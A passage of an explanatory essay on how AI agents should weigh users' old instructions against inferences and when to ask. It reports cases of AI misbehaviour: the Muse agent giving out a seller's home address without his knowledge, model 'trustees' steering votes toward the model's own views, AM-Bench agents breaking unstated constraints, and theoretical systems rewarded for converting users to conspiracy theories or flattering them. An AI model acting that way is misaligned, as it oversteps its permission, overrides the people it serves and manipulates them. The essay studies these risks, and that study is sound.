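and the trustee voted for the option with the higher total. An α near 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, and a small α mostly ignores it.

Suppose a model scores a new tax for a voter at 30 in the first period and 60 in each later period, and scores rejecting it at 50 in every period. With α at 0.3, the tax totals 56 and rejection totals 71, so the trustee votes no. With α at 1, the totals are 330 and 300, so the trustee votes yes. The voter's circumstances are the same in both cases, and someone other than the voter chose α.

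Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without describing a voter. On issues that divide experts, the trustees moved towards the model's own view when they gave more weight to the long term.

| Model | Delegate's votes matching the model's own view | Long-term trustee's votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
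| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |

For example, average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59 percent among the delegates to 92 percent among the trustees. The shift was largest among Republican and low-income voters.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on issues where experts agree, because trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. However, the models' own views matched the expert consensus on every one of these policies. A trustee that simply voted for the model's own view would have produced the same improvement, so the experiment can't show that the trustees reasoned well about anyone's interests. Separating the two explanations would require issues on which a model initially disagrees with the experts.

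The models are old, and because the voters were fictional, nobody can check what would have been good for them. Even so, the result closely resembles relatives projecting their own wishes onto patients. A relative who does this affects one patient, while a popular agent instructed to serve its users' long-term interests could push millions of people towards the same choices.

### Why trust in a relative may not transfer

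The patients who gave leeway gave it to particular people, usually family. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91 percent of patients wanted to include relatives in future discussions of their care, but only 36 percent wanted to include doctors. Patients who trust a relative may not trust their own doctor as much, so it would be rash to assume that they would trust software.

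Kim's participants expected a relative to have newer information than they did. This reason for giving leeway also applies to an agent, which might have newer information because it can see the Lisbon traveller's surgery in his calendar. Other likely reasons don't apply to an agent. A mother may give her daughter leeway partly to spare her guilt about departing from a form, and partly because the daughter will have to explain her decision to the rest of the family and live with it.

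Relatives have conflicts of interest as well. A son may stand to inherit, or be worn out by years of caring for his mother, but she usually knows this and can choose someone else. An agent's conflict is much harder to see. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* cites research suggesting that people facing a possible loss are sometimes more willing to delegate to AI because they think it has no selfish motives. That may be true of the software, but the company that runs it has to make money.

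*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of a broader shopping agent. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in the app, collect data on what they buy from competitors and steer them towards its advertisers. According to the brief, the company doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. The brief doesn't show that Amazon has acted on this incentive.

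They argue that disclosing such conflicts isn't enough, because the user never sees the options the agent rejected. They want US law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run agents, with at least four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
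3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

This duty would matter more as users gave agents more leeway. An agent told to buy whatever is best for the dog has much more room to favour a partner than one told to buy a particular brand of dog food from a particular shop. But Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors that are already regulated, such as health care and finance, so the duty might not cover ordinary shopping at first.

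Loyalty wouldn't solve every problem with giving an agent leeway. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb tried selling his keyboard through an agent, Muse, as an experiment, hoping to avoid some online bargaining. Within a day, Muse had given out his address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. Robb and the buyer later made up, and Meta contacted him about what had gone wrong.

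Nothing in the report suggests that Muse was serving Meta at Robb's expense. The first three obligations would probably have made no difference, and the fourth would have helped only if it covered giving out a home address. Muse needed some freedom over the price and the wording of messages to spare Robb the bargaining, but it didn't need to decide who learned where he lived. Robb gave Muse its permissions in a few taps, and Muse told a stranger he was at home without knowing whether he was. A friend selling the keyboard for him would have understood the limit on sharing his address without being told, and would have checked that he was in before sending anyone round. People can give a relative wide leeway in a few words because they can rely on that kind of understanding.

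## How an agent can weigh the record, the inference and the option of asking

A friend selling Matt Robb's keyboard would have known when to check with him. An agent needs a procedure for deciding when to ask. Decision theory offers a fairly simple one, but it depends on estimates that are hard to get right.

Suppose a woman told her agent 18 months ago to book hotels in quiet areas away from the centre. She now needs a non-refundable room in Chicago. In recent messages she has said how much she enjoys walking to restaurants after work, so the agent infers that she would rather stay in the centre. She would lose about $200 if the agent was wrong to follow the old instruction, and the same if it was wrong to depart from it.

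### Estimating whether the record still holds

The agent first estimates the chance that the instruction still matches what she wants. In the simple switching model, if preferences change at a rate of 0.15 a year, that chance is 82 percent for an 18-month-old record.

The agent then adjusts that figure for the new evidence, based on how accurate such evidence usually is. Suppose its inferences about whether a preference has changed are right 70 percent of the time. Among 1,000 users with a record like hers, 820 still want a quiet area and 180 don't. The agent correctly infers a change for 126 of the 180 and wrongly infers one for 246 of the 820. Of these 372 users, 246, or 66 percent, still want what they originally asked for, so the agent should book the quiet hotel.

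If the agent's inferences are right 90 percent of the time, it correctly detects 162 changes in preference and wrongly infers another 82. Only 34 percent of the users it flags still hold the old preference, so it should book the central hotel.

In general, if the record has a chance *p* of holding and the inference is right with probability *a*, the chance that the record holds after the agent infers a change is

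p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This falls below one half exactly when *a* is greater than *p*. So if there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, the agent should follow the inference only if it is more accurate than the record.

### What a question is worth

With the less accurate inference, booking the quiet hotel has a 34 percent chance of costing the woman $200, an expected loss of about $68. A correct answer from her would remove that loss, so asking is worth up to $68. If she could cancel the room for a $5 fee, a mistake would cost $5 and asking would be worth up to $1.70. If she would pay $2 to avoid an interruption, the agent should ask about the non-refundable room and book the cancellable one without asking.

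| Evidence of a change | Chance the record holds | Better guess | Value of asking, $200 mistake | Value of asking, $5 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Record | $36 | $0.90 |
| Inference right 70% of the time | 66% | Record | $68 | $1.70 |
| Inference right 90% of the time | 34% | Inference | $67 | $1.70 |
| Inference right 99% of the time | 4% | Inference | $9 | $0.20 |

The weak inference doesn't change which hotel the agent should book, but it nearly doubles the value of asking. An agent that used new evidence only to decide whether to override the record would miss this increase. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general calculation, in which an agent compares the result it expects after an answer with the result it expects now, and asks the user when the difference outweighs the burden of the question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related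 quantity, expected regret, to model when people ask.

Waiting is sometimes better than guessing or asking at once. If the woman is on a plane until the evening and the room will probably cost $20 more by then, waiting to ask her costs about $22, including the interruption, while guessing would lose $68 on average. For the cancellable room, waiting would cost more than the mistake.

The two mistakes often have different costs. The agent should then follow the record if

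(1 − P) × (cost of wrongly following the record) < P × (cost of wrongly following the inference)

where *P* is the updated chance that the record holds. At 66 percent, the inference becomes the better guess once wrongly following the record costs about twice as much as wrongly following the inference. A night on an airport bench after back surgery could easily cost the Lisbon traveller more than twice what an unnecessary direct flight would. But the calculation only helps to choose among things the agent already has permission to do, and it stops mattering once he says what he wants.

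### Where the calculation goes wrong

The example assumes that the inference is independent evidence. Suppose the agent makes three inferences, each right 70 percent of the time, and all three suggest that the woman's preference has changed. If they are independent, the chance that the record is still correct falls to 26 percent. If all three come from one message about a restaurant, they count as one inference and the chance stays at 66 percent. An agent that summarizes that message, then writes a profile based on the summary, could easily count it three times.

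The same error can make an old record look like stronger evidence than it is. Her last ten hotels may all have been in quiet areas because the agent booked them there on her instruction. Xu and colleagues describe personalised agents as a closed loop, in which an agent's actions shape the interactions it later learns from. The ten bookings are partly a record of the agent's own behaviour, so they are weak evidence of what she would have chosen herself.

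Developers also rarely know how accurate an agent's inferences are for one person. If an agent has made 20 checkable predictions about a user and 14 were right, its measured accuracy is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. That range is too wide to tell whether its inferences are more accurate than a record that is right 82 percent of the time. Average accuracy across users isn't enough to tell either, because people differ. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices were the better guide for about half the participants, written instructions were better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. A model's stated confidence is only a partial substitute for measured accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals but less so in medical diagnosis.

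Some losses can't sensibly be given a dollar value. An agent could value the harm of revealing someone's home address at $500 and then accept a 1 percent risk of it, an expected loss of $5, to avoid the $10 cost of asking. When a harm can't be undone, requiring permission is safer than relying on this calculation, particularly since the probabilities are uncertain.

Repeated questions also get worse answers. If the woman's answer is right only 80 percent of the time, asking about the $200 room is worth $28. If it is right only 66 percent of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the agent could do equally well by following the record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for this problem, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve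 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous programming commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated checker stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Programming commands can be hard to judge, and a question about hotels is easier. But if an agent asks about every hotel, meal and taxi, its user may still approve an expensive mistake without reading the request.

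Finally, the answer may reflect a passing mood. If the woman says after an exhausting day that she never wants to stay in a city centre again, the agent should book what she asks for on this trip, but it doesn't have to turn the remark into a permanent rule. It can choose a cancellable room if there is one and see whether she says the same next time.

### How often agents ask

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents ask when they lack information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could usually make good progress on, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and let the agent question a simulated user. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

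| Model | Tasks using online tools | Office tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking the user usually helped. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 42 percent without a user to question and 74 percent with one, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Opus 4.5 improved from 47 to 78 percent while asking fewer questions. Both models had solved every task when the instructions were complete, so asking recovered only part of the performance lost to missing information. A language model graded the questions and found unnecessary ones in 38 percent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault across all five models was poor wording, usually several questions packed into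 one.

The models also asked less often when told the user was busy. Over 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user ready to answer and told it not to guess, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its average progress improved by 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. An agent can therefore adjust roughly to how much its user minds being asked, though these are older models and the instructions were blunt.

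Pu and colleagues noticed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be harder for an agent than deleting it. The agent often made a confident wrong guess from the vague phrase, whereas an obvious gap might prompt it to ask. A stale preference could be worse, because an instruction like "quiet area" is clear and leaves no gap for the agent to notice.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of leaving different kinds of information out of an agent's instructions. It covered 20,160 runs, using five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context). Agents finished 77.0 percent of tasks with complete instructions and 13.8 percent when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they finished 77.5 percent, but every finished run broke a constraint.

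That last result is partly due to the test's design, which gave agents tools that could break the rules and scored them on rules they hadn't been told. It still shows why missing limits are dangerous. The work goes smoothly, so neither the agent nor the user has a reason to stop. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, success would have risen by 24 percentage points for missing goals but only 3 for missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about constraints. Asking also depended heavily on the harness. With NullClaw, one of the four harnesses, models asked in 26.6 percent of the runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the others.

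There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Cosmic, a software company, reports from an Anthropic study that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. According to TechRadar, Claude asked about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is encouraging, but these figures don't show whether Claude asked the right questions.

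Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't reliably work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. The usefulness reward depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The trained model beat the strongest outside competitor on three question-answering tests, although it was smaller.

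Other researchers have had the agent estimate the value of a question before asking it. Dong and colleagues tested this with models that played guessing games, diagnosed illnesses, shopped and chose flights. In the flight test, the agent saw five of a person's earlier choices and had to pick one of three new flights, but could first ask about things like price and stops. Across all the tests, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But with the largest penalty for asking that they tried, in the guessing and diagnosis test, it did worse than an agent that never asked anything. An agent can overestimate how much it will learn and so ask too many questions.

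### Machines that are unsure what their users want

These methods belong to a wider theory of *assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what she says and does.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the theory to conversations. They give the user and the agent the same reward,

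R = G(s, θ) − C

where *θ* is what the user wants, *G* measures how well the final result *s* satisfies it, and *C* is the cost to the user of reading questions, answering them or receiving the wrong action. The agent doesn't know *θ*, so it keeps a set of guesses with a weight for each. Before acting, it imagines what the user might answer to a question and how much better it could then do.

Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer. If it is certain that the woman wants a central hotel, no answer could change its plan, so asking has no value to it. If it gives her old instruction a 66 percent chance of still holding, letting her decide is worth up to $68. This is attractive because the agent listens in order to do its job well and needs no separate rule telling it to. But an agent can be certain and wrong. If it has counted one message as if it were three separate messages, it will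 defer too little without noticing the mistake.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated kitchen, where it prepared meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences when it could consult examples of other people's. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent, though it asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that asked at every opportunity did about six points worse than theirs. Their agent still left more than two in five preferences unmet.

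Another test let users correct the agent's mistakes. In a question-answering task, the paper's agent relied more on corrections, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Ordinary reasoning models did badly at this kind of judgment. With more time to reason, GPT-5.4 mini asked for very little clarification, apparently because it spent the extra effort improving its answer to the question it assumed the user meant. The users in all these tests were simulated, and real people may be less patient and less clear.

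### When the agent can change what its user wants

An assistance game of this kind assumes that *θ* already exists and that the agent can discover it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the agent's own actions can change *θ*.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If the system's goal is to maximise

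Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

where each action *aₜ* is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, *θₜ*, the later gains exceed the first loss by the third step. The best plan is to convert him and keep going. The system doesn't need to have any interest in conspiracy theories. It earns a higher score from a user who is easy to please, and making him easy to please is one way to get there.

Carroll and colleagues also give a more familiar case, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice would then be content but eating badly, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

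Scoring every action by the person's original preferences, Σ R(aₜ; θ₀), doesn't solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it is rewarded for keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. This scoring can also leave people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored actions by that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

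These scoring rules resemble the two sides of the argument about Margo. Judging everything by her original preferences gives the earlier Margo full authority, while judging by her preferences at the time favours the later Margo. But an agent may have caused the change in its user's preferences, whereas Margo's doctors didn't cause the change in hers.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of the incentive to convert Bob, since the system benefits from doing so only after a few steps. But it can also make the system overlook later harm. Clickbait gets attention at once and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it where a more far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows only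 a course of action that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

The examples are deliberately small, and they show which behavior would earn reward, not what today's agents do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery may be a real instance, because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, and flattery can raise a rating without improving the answer.

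Later work on agents' memories has dealt more with how users' preferences change than with how agents influence them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats what a user wants as a hidden state that changes over time, but in its equations the next state depends only on the previous one, whereas in Carroll's it also depends on what the system did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues hold the user's wish fixed for the whole conversation. Both simplifications are reasonable for a single task but less so for an agent that chooses someone's hotels for five years. A developer could look for influence by giving a random group of users more varied suggestions and comparing their later choices with everyone else's.

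### Building the rule into an agent

Few developers will run the full calculation for every booking, but they can design agents so that its main inputs are available and its errors are cheap. The Lisbon traveller's rule, for example, could look like this in storage:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Book the cheapest fare, regardless of connections |
| Source | He said so, two years ago |
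| Reason | He was paying for his own travel |
| Applies to | Trips he pays for himself |
| Status | Active |
| Ask again if | His health, budget or employer changes |

**An agent should store reasons and context (partly tested).** HabitusMem stores each preference as a claim, along with the evidence for it, where it applies, and whether it is active, superseded or withdrawn. On a test of personalised answers, it scored 53.7 percent with one model, compared with 48.9 percent for the best rival memory system and 56.9 percent when the model read the whole history. Most of the gain came from training the software to write its notes for the request at hand. Labelling the notes with these fields added only 1.3 to 1.9 points over plain notes. For tasks such as placing orders, the labels raised average success slightly but lowered the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.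 Lu and colleagues didn't test storing the user's reasons, so the case for storing them still rests on argument alone.

An agent could ask users to review their instructions after life events, but this idea has been only partly tested. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that revises stored memories after such events. They tested it only on simulated users and didn't check whether real users are better off if an agent then asks them to review their instructions.

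**The agent can show the user what it is relying on (only argued for).** For the Chicago trip, the agent could write, "I'm looking in quiet areas because you asked for that 18 months ago. Is that still right?" This reminds her of the old instruction, which people often misremember, and explains why the agent is asking. People may also read plans more carefully than individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so this isn't a fair test, but one readable plan for a trip is probably a better use of the woman's attention than twelve requests for approval.

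**Making actions reversible (tested only in simulation).** Nguyen-Hien's agent needed less clarification when simulated users could correct its answers, but the experiment didn't involve real reversals such as returning a parcel or cancelling a room. The argument for reversibility is still strong because it holds even when the agent's estimates are wrong. Cutting the cost of a mistake from $200 to $5 reduces the expected loss by 97.5 percent, whether the record had an 82 percent or a 34 percent chance of holding. The user has to notice the mistake in time, so the agent should tell her what it booked and when free cancellation ends. If an action can't be reversed, such as sharing a home address, the agent should ask first.
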